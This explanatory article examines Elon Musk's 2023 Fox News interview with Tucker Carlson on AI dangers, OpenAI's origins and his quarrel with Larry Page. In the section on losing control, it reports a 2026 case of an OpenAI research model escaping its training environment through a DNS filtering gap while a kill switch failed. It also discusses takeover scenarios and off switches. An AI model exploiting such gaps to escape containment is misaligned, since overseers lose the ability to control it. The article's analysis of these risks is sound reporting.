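# Tucker Carlson's April 2023 Fox News interview with Elon Musk on the dangers of AI

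## What was the interview, and how did Carlson and the press present it?

On 17 and 18 April 2023, the American cable channel Fox News broadcast a two-part interview in which the businessman Elon Musk told the host Tucker Carlson that artificial intelligence could destroy civilization. Musk called for a government regulator, explained why he had helped start the AI company OpenAI, and announced TruthGPT, a rival to OpenAI's chatbot. His company xAI, which he had set up that March, later made the chatbot Grok. He also sued OpenAI, and the case went to trial in 2026. Much of what he told Carlson can therefore now be checked.

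### Background

Carlson hosted *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, an hour-long political talk show that aired on weekdays at 8 p.m. Fox News (2023) reported that the show averaged 3.3 million viewers in March 2023, the largest audience in cable news. The New York Times' *How Tucker Carlson Stoked White Fear to Conquer Cable* placed him in a long line of American nativists, and said he provoked outrage and then shared his viewers' sense of being victims of it.

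Musk ran the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and, since October 2022, Twitter, for which he had paid $44 billion. He had co-chaired the board of OpenAI when it began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and left the board in early 2018. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes prose on request. By the following spring Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, and Google had released a competing chatbot, Bard.

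About three weeks before the interview, Musk signed what became known as the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published it in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had no legal force, but it put Musk on record as wanting the whole field to slow down, and reporters used it to criticize him when he announced his own chatbot.

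### The two broadcasts

A photograph caption in Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) dates the recording to 13 April. The next day Fox released a preview clip and a press release, which said Musk would discuss how AI "could change the planet forever", along with Twitter, Tesla and the latest SpaceX launch. Gingrich 360 reposted the clip's words, in which Musk said AI was more dangerous than badly maintained aircraft or badly made cars because it had some real chance of ending civilization.

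A second clip, which followed on Sunday 16 April, did not mention AI. In it, Musk claimed that government agencies had been able to see everything on Twitter before he bought it. Fox had therefore promoted the interview with two different stories before it aired, and later coverage was divided between much the same two. AI was already in the news that weekend. CBS's *60 Minutes* ran a feature on Google's AI work on Sunday evening, and Musk tweeted that he had used his only private meeting with President Obama to urge AI regulation.

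The first part, on Monday 17 April, covered most of the AI discussion: the dangers, the regulator, the founding of OpenAI and the plan for TruthGPT. It also covered Musk's changes at Twitter. On Tuesday the two men returned to AI, discussing elections and how a government might shut down a data centre in an emergency, then talked about birth rates and extraterrestrial life.

The audience was ordinary by Carlson's standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Tucker Carlson's final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games in cable TV* (2023) reported Nielsen figures of 3.223 million viewers for 18 April, the show's best night that week and seventh among all prime-time cable programmes. The paper gave no separate figure for 17 April, but that night's audience must have been between 3.223 million and the 2.646 million who watched on Friday, the show's weakest night. Adweek (2023) reported that the programme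 averaged 3.39 million viewers the week before, when Carlson interviewed Donald Trump. Neither night with Musk reached that average or the March average.

### Carlson's framing

Carlson previewed the interview twice on 17 April, first on the morning programme *Fox & Friends* and then in his introduction that evening.

Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers* records the morning appearance. Carlson said that Musk's position had never changed and summed it up as "This is as dangerous as nuclear weapons." In a ranking that was more his own than Musk's, he said that enslavement by autonomous machines was one danger, but the "deeper problem" was that AI would dishonestly shape what people believed was real. He worried that somebody could program it to lie for political effect and sway elections, which he was willing to call an attack on democracy.

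The blog post *Could artificial intelligence pose a threat to humanity?* paraphrases Carlson's script for the evening introduction, so it conveys his argument but not his exact words. Carlson said that Musk helped found OpenAI as an open, nonprofit project, on the theory that AI was less likely to serve bad ends if everyone had access to it. Musk then became busy with SpaceX and Tesla and lost some of his control. In Carlson's account, OpenAI became a commercial business backed by Microsoft and controlled to some degree by the Democratic Party. He said Musk regards this shift as a threat to human civilization, perhaps a more alarming one than thermonuclear weapons. Carlson then told viewers that the conversation had taken place in a Los Angeles hotel room and that he would show all of it over two nights.

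In that version, the threat to civilization is a change in who controls OpenAI. The blog offers no evidence that the Democratic Party had any control over the company, and Musk's argument does not depend on that claim. RICentral's *Musk on AI regulation* quotes him as saying that humans came out ahead of chimpanzees because they are smarter, and that nobody can predict what will happen when something "vastly smarter than the smartest person" comes along. If that reasoning is right, the danger is the same whoever owns the AI, including a company run by Republicans.

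Musk complained to Carlson that developers were training AI to be politically correct, which he called "another way of being untruthful", and his plan for TruthGPT grew out of that complaint. Carlson granted that AI had its "cool parts", such as writing songs and college papers, and asked him to be more precise about the danger. According to Western Standard, a Canadian news site, Musk first answered that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than the cleverest human at nearly all mental work, might write so persuasively on social media that it shifted public opinion without anyone noticing.

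Carlson and Musk both worried about what people would come to believe, but they disagreed about who would do the deceiving. Carlson feared that a programmer with a political allegiance would use AI to do it. Musk, in his answer, described an AI that itself keeps working out what people find convincing. He combined the two ideas on the second night, as Halon (2023) reported for Fox in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*. Musk said people would very likely use AI as a tool in elections, but if it was smart enough, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?"

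Carlson's questions in the hotel room were also less partisan than his remarks outside it. He asked whether AI could reach a point where people could no longer turn it off and it made their decisions. On *Fox & Friends*, he had ranked this danger, which researchers call loss of control, below political lying. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely," according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control Of Civilization*. A viewer who skipped the introduction would have heard a fairly conventional account of AI risk, with some complaints about political bias.

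### Twitter, private messages, birth rates and aliens

Much of the conversation was not about AI, and several outlets focused on those parts. Musk said he had cut 80 per cent of Twitter's staff. "Turns out you don't need all that many people to run Twitter," he told Carlson, who called it one of the great business stories of the year. The Independent headlined its article *Tucker Carlson laughs at people being laid off in Elon Musk interview*. UnHerd (2023) led with Musk's attack on Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for spending $400 million on get-out-the-vote campaigns that Musk considered a front for helping Democrats.

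In the most serious of these claims, Musk said that government agencies "effectively had full access to everything that was going on at Twitter", including users' direct messages. He said the extent of this access "blew my mind". The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Tosses Out Wild, Unsubstantiated Claim During Tucker Carlson Interview* noted that he offered no evidence for the claim.

Philip Bump of The Washington Post examined the claim in more detail in an analysis that a blog excerpted under the heading *Musk Full Interview* (2023). After buying Twitter, Musk had given internal documents to sympathetic writers, who published them as the "Twitter Files". One instalment hinted that the government had paid Twitter more than $3 million to censor people. American law lets investigators demand user data from companies such as Twitter, which are reimbursed for the cost of complying. According to Bump,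 the money was reimbursement for ordinary data requests, and Twitter's most recent figures showed that it had turned down three requests in ten. He thought Carlson was now repeating this story to Musk, who had promoted it.

Bump also argued that Musk's answers were consistent with lawful requests and never quite endorsed what Carlson was hinting at. That seems generous, since "full access to everything" is hard to reconcile with a company that refuses nearly a third of investigators' requests. Bump acknowledged that some agency might have had illicit access, but neither Musk nor Carlson gave viewers a reason to think so.

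On the second night, Musk said that civilizations rise and fall and that falling birth rates worried him. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Says Birth Control and Abortion Might Lead to End* took its headline from his suggestion that contraception and abortion were part of the problem. Fox News' *Elon Musk* opens with him saying that he had seen no evidence of aliens and would tweet it immediately if he did. Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson and Elon Musk Discussed 'The Urge to Have Sex'* covered both evenings as comedy.

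### How the press covered the AI claims

Reporters who did concentrate on AI mostly wrote about Musk's position and did not examine his argument. In *Elon Musk warns AI could cause 'civilization destruction'*, Duffy and Maruf wrote for CNN that Musk was warning about a technology he was investing in. They listed Tesla's annual AI day, his part in founding OpenAI, his plan to use AI on Twitter to detect manipulation of public opinion, and a Financial Times report that he was hiring for an AI start-up. They also described the regulator he wanted, which would study AI, then consult the industry, and only then propose rules.

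The Associated Press led with TruthGPT and Musk's claim that ChatGPT had a liberal bias. Its reporters had found a Nevada filing showing that X.AI Corp., with Musk as director, was formed on 9 March, before the pause letter appeared. They added that American safety regulators were investigating a fatal crash in which a Tesla that may have been driving itself hit a parked fire engine. This background was awkward for someone calling for AI regulation, but it doesn't affect whether he was right to call for it.

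Alex Webb's *Wait, what did Elon say about Larry Page?* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2023) counted the warnings about AI among Musk's "greatest hits" and found only one moment of the interview interesting. This was Musk's account of late-night arguments with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, which Musk said had led to OpenAI. Webb was interested in Page, who had not spoken in public since 2015 and whose private conversations almost never reach the press. Futurism, a technology site, also picked out this story, which it found "not entirely implausible", and compared Carlson to a confused puppy.

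Conservative outlets kept closer to Carlson's emphasis. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* reported the warning about civilization and the case for regulation, and ended with Musk's remark that "they're training the AI to lie". Fox's own article on the *Fox & Friends* appearance described ChatGPT as the work of progressive programmers. From the left, Pakman (2023) accused Carlson in *Dominion vs Fox trial starts, Elon Musk's Tucker interview is wacky* of "sucking up to Musk" and laughing at unfunny jokes. The complaint about deference is fair for the Twitter passages, where a tougher interviewer would have asked for evidence, though Carlson did at least press for specifics on AI.

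None of the reports by CNN, the Associated Press or Fox quoted an AI researcher on whether Musk's reasoning was sound. Readers could learn that he was inconsistent or alarmed, but not much about whether his alarm was justified.

Carlson also wrongly told *Fox & Friends* that ChatGPT was now "a commercial product owned by Microsoft and Google". OpenAI owned ChatGPT; Microsoft was an investor in the company and Google was a competitor. The error contradicted Musk's account that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

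The Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service attached to the site Carlson co-founded, described OpenAI as a firm Musk "co-founded with Google co-founder Larry Page". Page had no part in founding OpenAI. The foundation offers its articles free to other publishers, and The Daily BS (2023) reprinted this one without correcting the error.

The Daily Wire reported Musk as saying that he helped create ChatGPT, and Carlson said Musk had helped fund its development. Both confused ChatGPT with OpenAI, which Musk did help create and fund. He left OpenAI's board more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and in the year after he left, the company was still far from working on such a product.

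Outlets also differed on what Musk said he was a fan of. The Associated Press reported that he called himself a "big fan" of regulating AI, other coverage said he was a "big fan" of AI itself, and Western Standard called him "not necessarily a fan of regulation". None of them printed the full sentence. The longer quotations leave little doubt that he wanted AI regulated, even though he found regulation arduous as a maker of cars and rockets. Western Standard also reported his fear that AI "replicates public opinion", but he surely said "manipulates", as The Daily Wire reported.

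### The Dominion settlement and Carlson's dismissal

The interview aired the same week that Fox settled a defamation lawsuit brought by Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, over false claims about the 2020 presidential election. According to a report in Fortune (2023), the lawsuit revealed that executives and star hosts, including Carlson, did not believe those claims while the network aired them. Fox settled on 18 April for $787 million, a figure given in the source list of Czopek (2023), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. That evening Carlson showed the second half of the Musk interview and did not mention the settlement.

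Carlson ended his last programme, on Friday 21 April, by telling viewers he would be back on Monday. On Monday 24 April Fox announced that it and Carlson had "agreed to part ways", and gave no reason. Accounts of who made the decision differ. Poynter, a journalism institute, said that Lachlan Murdoch, chief executive of the parent company, and Suzanne Scott, who ran Fox News, had made it on the Friday night. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that the decision came from Lachlan's father Rupert, the chairman, with advice from board members. *Fox ratings tumble in Tucker Carlson slot after his firing* (Bauder, 2023) reports that the substitute host drew 1.33 million viewers on one night that week.

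Neither of those accounts links the timing to Musk, and Fox had no evident reason to regret interviewing him. When Fox News published its April ratings, it credited the interviews with Musk and Trump for the 8 p.m. hour's average of 3.055 million viewers.

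## What dangers did Musk describe, and what did he want done about them?

Musk argued that AI is dangerous because nobody can foresee what something much smarter than people would do. He then described how AI might manipulate public opinion, and agreed when Carlson asked whether it could also seize control. He wanted a federal regulator, and a way for the government to cut power to data centres in an emergency.

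### The argument from intelligence

Musk based his argument on a comparison with chimpanzees. According to the Observer-Reporter's summary, he said they were stronger and more agile than people but less intelligent. A machine smarter than any human would surpass people in the ability that had put them ahead. He called its arrival the singularity, a term he took from the physics of black holes, because nobody knows what comes afterwards.

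Musk said AI was more dangerous than badly made cars or aircraft. NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* has the fullest version of this claim, in which he said the probability of "civilizational destruction" was "nontrivial", even if people might think it small.

Musk put no number on the probability of an AI catastrophe. His comparison with cars and aircraft makes most sense as a claim about expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A badly designed airliner might kill several hundred people. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be eight million, far more than any plausible manufacturing fault could kill. Musk therefore didn't need to show that disaster was likely, and someone who thought he was exaggerating the odds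 might still have to agree that AI was more dangerous than cars or aircraft.

The argument's weak point is the earlier step from unpredictability to danger. Being unable to predict an outcome doesn't show that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand and not one in a billion. Unpredictable things sometimes turn out well, and humans have not wiped out chimpanzees. To support this step, Musk could have argued that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which is the problem of alignment, and that many of the goals it might acquire instead would bring it into conflict with people. AI safety researchers argue this at length, but the passages of the interview that news outlets quoted contain no such premise.

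Musk has since put figures on the risk. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, he said the chance that AI would end humanity was about 10 or 20 per cent, and that he probably agreed on this with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent. Next to those figures, "nontrivial" looks like an understatement. But he showed no calculation for either, so they are better evidence of his worry than of the size of the risk.

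### Persuasion and elections

When Carlson asked for specifics, Musk began with the saying that the pen is mightier than the sword and described an AI that keeps learning how to sway people on social media. He ended by asking, as The Daily Wire quoted him, "how would we even know?" if such an AI manipulated public opinion in a very bad way.

On the second night, Carlson asked what AI would do to democracy, and Musk said that was why he had brought up its influence on elections. He thought AI already wrote well enough to influence them. According to Fox News, he said that most people could not write as well as ChatGPT and that nobody, except perhaps Shakespeare, could write that well that fast.

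This was the danger he explained best, and it is also the one that researchers have since been able to test.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that no AI had tried to persuade. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, and Grok-3, from Musk's company, shifted it by 9.1. A month after people had talked to an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of its effect remained.

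The team also built something close to the learning process Musk had described. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two freely downloadable models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

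So an AI can learn what convinces people without being superintelligent. The same results give little reason to expect a sudden leap in persuasiveness as models grow. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive, and a hundred times as much would make it 3.2 points more persuasive. For now, at least, a developer's choices in training matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but which OpenAI had trained differently, were 3.5 points apart.

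In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) summarized for Cornell University a study in which Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had already made up their minds about Trump.

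Even the American effects are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on people's vote at less than one percentage point. They added that about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatbots persuaded people best by piling up facts and evidence, not by the psychological cunning that Musk's answer suggests. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

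Many of the facts were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 per cent of the claims it produced would be inaccurate.

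These studies are less useful for answering Musk's question about how anyone would know, because participants in both knew they were talking to AI. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments also knew it would try to persuade them. Waldron describes a third study, by some of the same researchers, in which an AI's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. That suggests a disguised chatbot could persuade people too.

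Getting their attention would be more difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would choose to have long, dense political discussions with a machine. People already read Twitter, so posts there avoid this problem, but the posts are probably less persuasive. Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

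In all these experiments, people decided which side the AI would argue for. The results support Musk's prediction that campaigns would use AI as a tool, but not his further suggestion that AI might end up using the campaigners.

### Losing control

Musk made the takeover claim while talking about regulation. He said that if governments waited to regulate AI until "after something terrible has happened", it might already be in control. Carlson seems to have been reacting to this when he asked, "That's real?", in the exchange the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted. He then asked about AI taking control, and Musk replied "absolutely". National Review also quotes Musk as saying, "That's definitely where things are headed."

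This was a much bolder statement than his earlier one, because it treated loss of control as certain rather than as a risk that a reasonable person might consider small. Musk may have meant that people will hand more and more decisions to machines, which could happen without destroying civilization. Carlson's question added to the ambiguity by combining an AI that seizes power, one that nobody can switch off and one that makes people's choices, and Musk agreed to all of it at once. The outlets that quoted the exchange report no follow-up about how an AI would gain control, why it would try to, or how soon.

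Musk had given a better explanation in July 2017, at a meeting of American state governors covered in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017). There he imagined an AI that raised the value of defence investments by using hacking and disinformation to start a war. The example supplies a premise missing from the Carlson interview, that an AI could pursue an ordinary goal by catastrophic means. It also shows how manipulation could itself lead to disaster. Musk used the line about the pen and the sword there too.

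On the second night of the interview, Musk discussed what to do if an AI got out of control. Some commentators had proposed blowing up data centres as a last resort. Musk preferred a contingency plan that let the government shut off their electricity: "you can just cut the power." If administrators' passwords no longer worked and software commands failed to stop the system, he said, people would probably want "some kind of hardware off switch", though he admitted he had no precise answer.

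The plan is sensible but limited. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so cutting them off from the grid would not be enough. The plan would also fail if the AI had copied itself to machines elsewhere, or if nobody noticed the problem in time. It would not protect against covert persuasion, which Musk himself said people might never detect.

OpenAI ran into a small version of this problem in 2026. On 20 September, one of its internal research models escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that the company's kill switch failed. It was the second such escape. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported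 that OpenAI had improved its security after an earlier incident involving an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but that the improvements were not enough. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new arrangements. It now trains these models without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI operates this system itself, whereas Musk wanted the government to have its own switch.

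Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt the takeover scenario. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who worked for many years at Meta, has long argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not have it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* probably makes the best case for doubt. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They argue that an AI that pursued its instructions in absurd or destructive ways would usually fail at minor tasks first, and nobody would then put it in charge of important ones. If they are right, Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is misleading, because chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or decide what they could access.

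The escapes at OpenAI count partly against this reply. The model in September gained access that nobody had meant to give it, after the company had already tried to fix the problem. But the failure came to light during research, the company was able to stop work, and it changed its methods, which is roughly what the sceptics expect. A kill switch that fails is also different from a model that disables one. The incident makes Musk's call for a dependable off switch look well founded, but it gives much weaker support to his claim that humanity is definitely heading for a loss of control.

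### The regulator

Musk's main proposal was an American agency to oversee AI. He pointed out that agencies already oversee food, drugs and aviation because mistakes in those fields can hurt the public. The AI agency would study the technology and consult the industry before proposing rules, which Musk hoped the major AI companies would "grudgingly" accept, according to PYMNTS.

The steps Musk proposed for AI are milder than the comparison with aviation implies. He told Carlson that a large rocket cannot take off without a launch licence, which perhaps half a dozen federal agencies have to approve. His steps for AI did not include a licence or any other approval before a company trains or releases a model. The procedure is also slow, although he had just signed a letter asking for an immediate pause.

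Musk wanted to act quickly because he believed that regulation after a disaster might come too late. The agencies he admired had mostly developed in response to disasters. Congress greatly strengthened the Food and Drug Administration in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, and created what became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Learning from accidents works when a society survives them and can still change the rules. If Musk was right about the possible scale of an AI accident, that might not be possible afterward, and this is the strongest part of his case for acting early.

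Musk had said almost all of this before. In 2017 he told the governors that regulation had to be "proactive", and compared AI with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food. He also said that companies cannot easily slow down alone, because shareholders will ask why a competitor is moving faster, so a regulator has to make all of them pause together. Repeating this in 2023 would have partly answered the reporters who found it hypocritical of him to call for caution while starting an AI company, since someone can want a rule that binds everyone and still compete while there isn't one.

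His public statements after the interview were mostly consistent with it. At a British government summit on AI safety in November 2023, he said that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*). In August 2024, he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that OpenAI opposed. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down completely, much as he had suggested to Carlson. The bill would probably have applied to his own company, xAI, so supporting it could have gone against his interests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

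His record since then is more mixed. In July 2025 xAI agreed to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, but objected that other parts would harm innovation. Musk also spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump, who on his first day back in office revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Musk had many reasons for backing Trump, and they evidently mattered more to him than AI regulation.

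By December 2026 the United States still had no federal AI regulator. Congress was considering bills to create one in the Commerce Department but had passed none. Some states had gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. These laws let officials learn more about what the companies are doing, which was the first step Musk proposed. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model or gives the government a switch to cut off a data centre's power.

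## Does the evidence support Musk's account of OpenAI and Larry Page?

The evidence supports the outline of Musk's story. He and Page did argue about AI, at least one other person has written that he heard Page call Musk a speciesist, and OpenAI's founders did want a counterweight to Google. But the insult probably didn't cause OpenAI's creation, as Musk later testified. His account also leaves out his own attempt to turn OpenAI into a company under his control.

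### What Musk told Carlson

Musk said he and Page had been close friends. He said he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto, where they talked late into the night about AI safety, and he came to think Page wasn't taking it seriously. Futurism quoted him as saying that Page wanted "a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible." According to Musk, Page called him a speciesist when he asked how they would make sure humanity was all right. Musk said there had been witnesses but didn't name any.

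Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Musk said that the two together had about three-quarters of the world's AI talent, and that Page, who was in charge, didn't seem to care about safety. Musk said he therefore helped create OpenAI as an open nonprofit, that Page "got very upset" about it, and that they had not spoken for years. He said he then took his "eye off the ball", and OpenAI became a closed, commercial business that Microsoft strongly influenced, if not controlled outright.

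Page confirmed the friendship while it lasted. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes him telling the writer Ashlee Vance that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask if he could come over. In 2014 Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity.

Whether Page himself used the phrase "digital god" is less certain. Musk's "if you will" suggests that he was characterizing Page's ambition, not quoting him. A tweet that Futurism reproduced nevertheless attributed the phrase to Page.

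### The quarrel

The best support for Musk's account comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and heard the two men argue. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark wrote that Page saw digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

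Musk had given Tegmark's institute $10 million in 2015, so Tegmark wasn't a neutral observer. But he published the story six years before the Carlson interview and well before Musk sued OpenAI, so neither man can have invented it for either occasion.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley and names two of the guests, the investors Luke Nosek and Reid Hoffman. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why it would matter if machines overtook people in intelligence or even consciousness, and Musk answered that he was pro-human.

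The New York Times published its own reconstruction in December 2023, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reprinted. In that account, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit after dinner on the first night of a Napa Valley party. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which summarizes the Times account, says the party was for Musk's 44th birthday, in 2015.

Musk and Page may have had this argument more than once, but Isaacson and the Times describe such similar scenes that one of them probably has the year wrong. The later date is somewhat more likely, because Musk gave 2015 in court and the institute through which Tegmark worked with Musk did not exist until 2014.

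The setting has also changed in Musk's retellings. Carlson's viewers would have pictured a late-night conversation at Page's house, though the mention of witnesses fits a party better. On 1 December 2026, Tablet, an American Jewish magazine, released a podcast interview in which Musk described both settings. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says he stayed with Page once or twice a month and discussed AI with him dozens of times, perhaps a hundred or more. He says the turning point then came at his birthday party in Napa, in front of many friends.

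Accounts of what Page said vary more. Musk gave the harshest version under oath on 28 April 2026. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports him saying that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. In the version from the Tablet interview, Page objects only to Musk's insistence that the future must contain people as well as machine consciousness. Tegmark describes Page as optimistic that things will go well. Isaacson's account is closer to Musk's testimony, but in it Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, which is not the same as accepting that they might kill everyone.

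Page has not publicly confirmed or denied any of this. His silence proves little, because he had mostly stopped speaking in public years before Musk told Carlson the story. As a result, the public hears about his views only from other people, mostly Musk.

### What the insult meant

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It means giving the interests of one's own species extra weight just because it is one's own. Singer used the idea to argue that an animal's suffering matters as much as equal suffering in a human, and Page applied it to artificial minds that nobody had yet built.

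Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has defended a position close to Page's. He argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for more intelligent machines to succeed them rather than try to keep control. This view is easiest to appreciate if such machines count as humanity's descendants, since parents don't usually mind their children outliving and surpassing them. If thought, feeling and curiosity are what make human life valuable, it seems arbitrary to care whether they occur in a brain or a computer.

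The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued for putting humans first in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He denied that favouring humans resembles racism. He argued that people have no standpoint outside human life from which to judge every species impartially, and that loyalty to other humans needs no further justification. Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the universe would be better off without people. He thought the only question left then would be which side you were on. Musk told Tablet that he had asked Page almost exactly the same question.

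Musk doesn't need to go as far as Williams. Someone who gave humans and machines equal weight could still be appalled if machines killed eight billion people. The birth of eight billion other people wouldn't excuse those deaths either. No one knows whether advanced machines would be conscious, and if they weren't, a universe that contained only them would have lost the consciousness Page is supposed to have valued. Page's accusation applies only to someone who would rank machines below people even if the machines were conscious.

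Musk may well be such a person. The Tablet interviewer asked what makes human consciousness superior to an advanced AI's if people are not made in God's image. Musk replied that there was a "good chance" they were, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026), and pointed out that Tesla had given its Optimus robot a human form. That doesn't answer the question, since by the same reasoning Optimus is made in its creators' image too. Later in the interview he gave a better argument, that people should remain as a last line of defence because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence will be.

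### Who started OpenAI, and why

Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Emails that emerged in the lawsuit make his account hard to accept.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some kind of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, with a small founding team and a five-person governing board, and Musk agreed to all of it.

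Musk turned 44 four days later. If Page insulted him at that birthday party, the two founders had already agreed on the plan. If Isaacson's date is right, the insult came first, but nothing followed from it for two years. Google invested in SpaceX during that time, in January 2015, which suggests that Musk and Page had not yet fallen out for good.

The evidence supports Musk's broader explanation of OpenAI's purpose, although Altman proposed the project. Musk distrusted Page before OpenAI was planned. Isaacson reports that Musk tried to persuade Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, not to sell to Google, telling him that Page should not control the future of AI. In his first email, Altman also gave competition with Google as a reason for the project.

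No count of AI talent seems to support Musk's figure of three-quarters. Google and DeepMind were probably the two strongest laboratories in 2015, but Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and several universities also employed leading researchers. OpenAI recruited founding staff from Stanford, Berkeley and Facebook.

OpenAI's most important recruit, Ilya Sutskever, did come from Google. He joined on a $1.9 million salary and became chief scientist. Musk told Isaacson, and repeated in court, that Page felt betrayed by the hiring and refused to see him any more. The hiring more likely caused the final break than the insult did, and it fits Musk's statement to Carlson that Page was upset over OpenAI. Altman has acknowledged Musk's help with recruitment, calling him a "talent magnet" in remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted.

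### How much Musk gave

Musk's figures for his donations to OpenAI have fallen over time. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had given about $100 million. Two months later he told CNBC it was roughly $50 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. In his 2024 complaint he put the total at more than $44 million, and at the trial he said it was $38 million.

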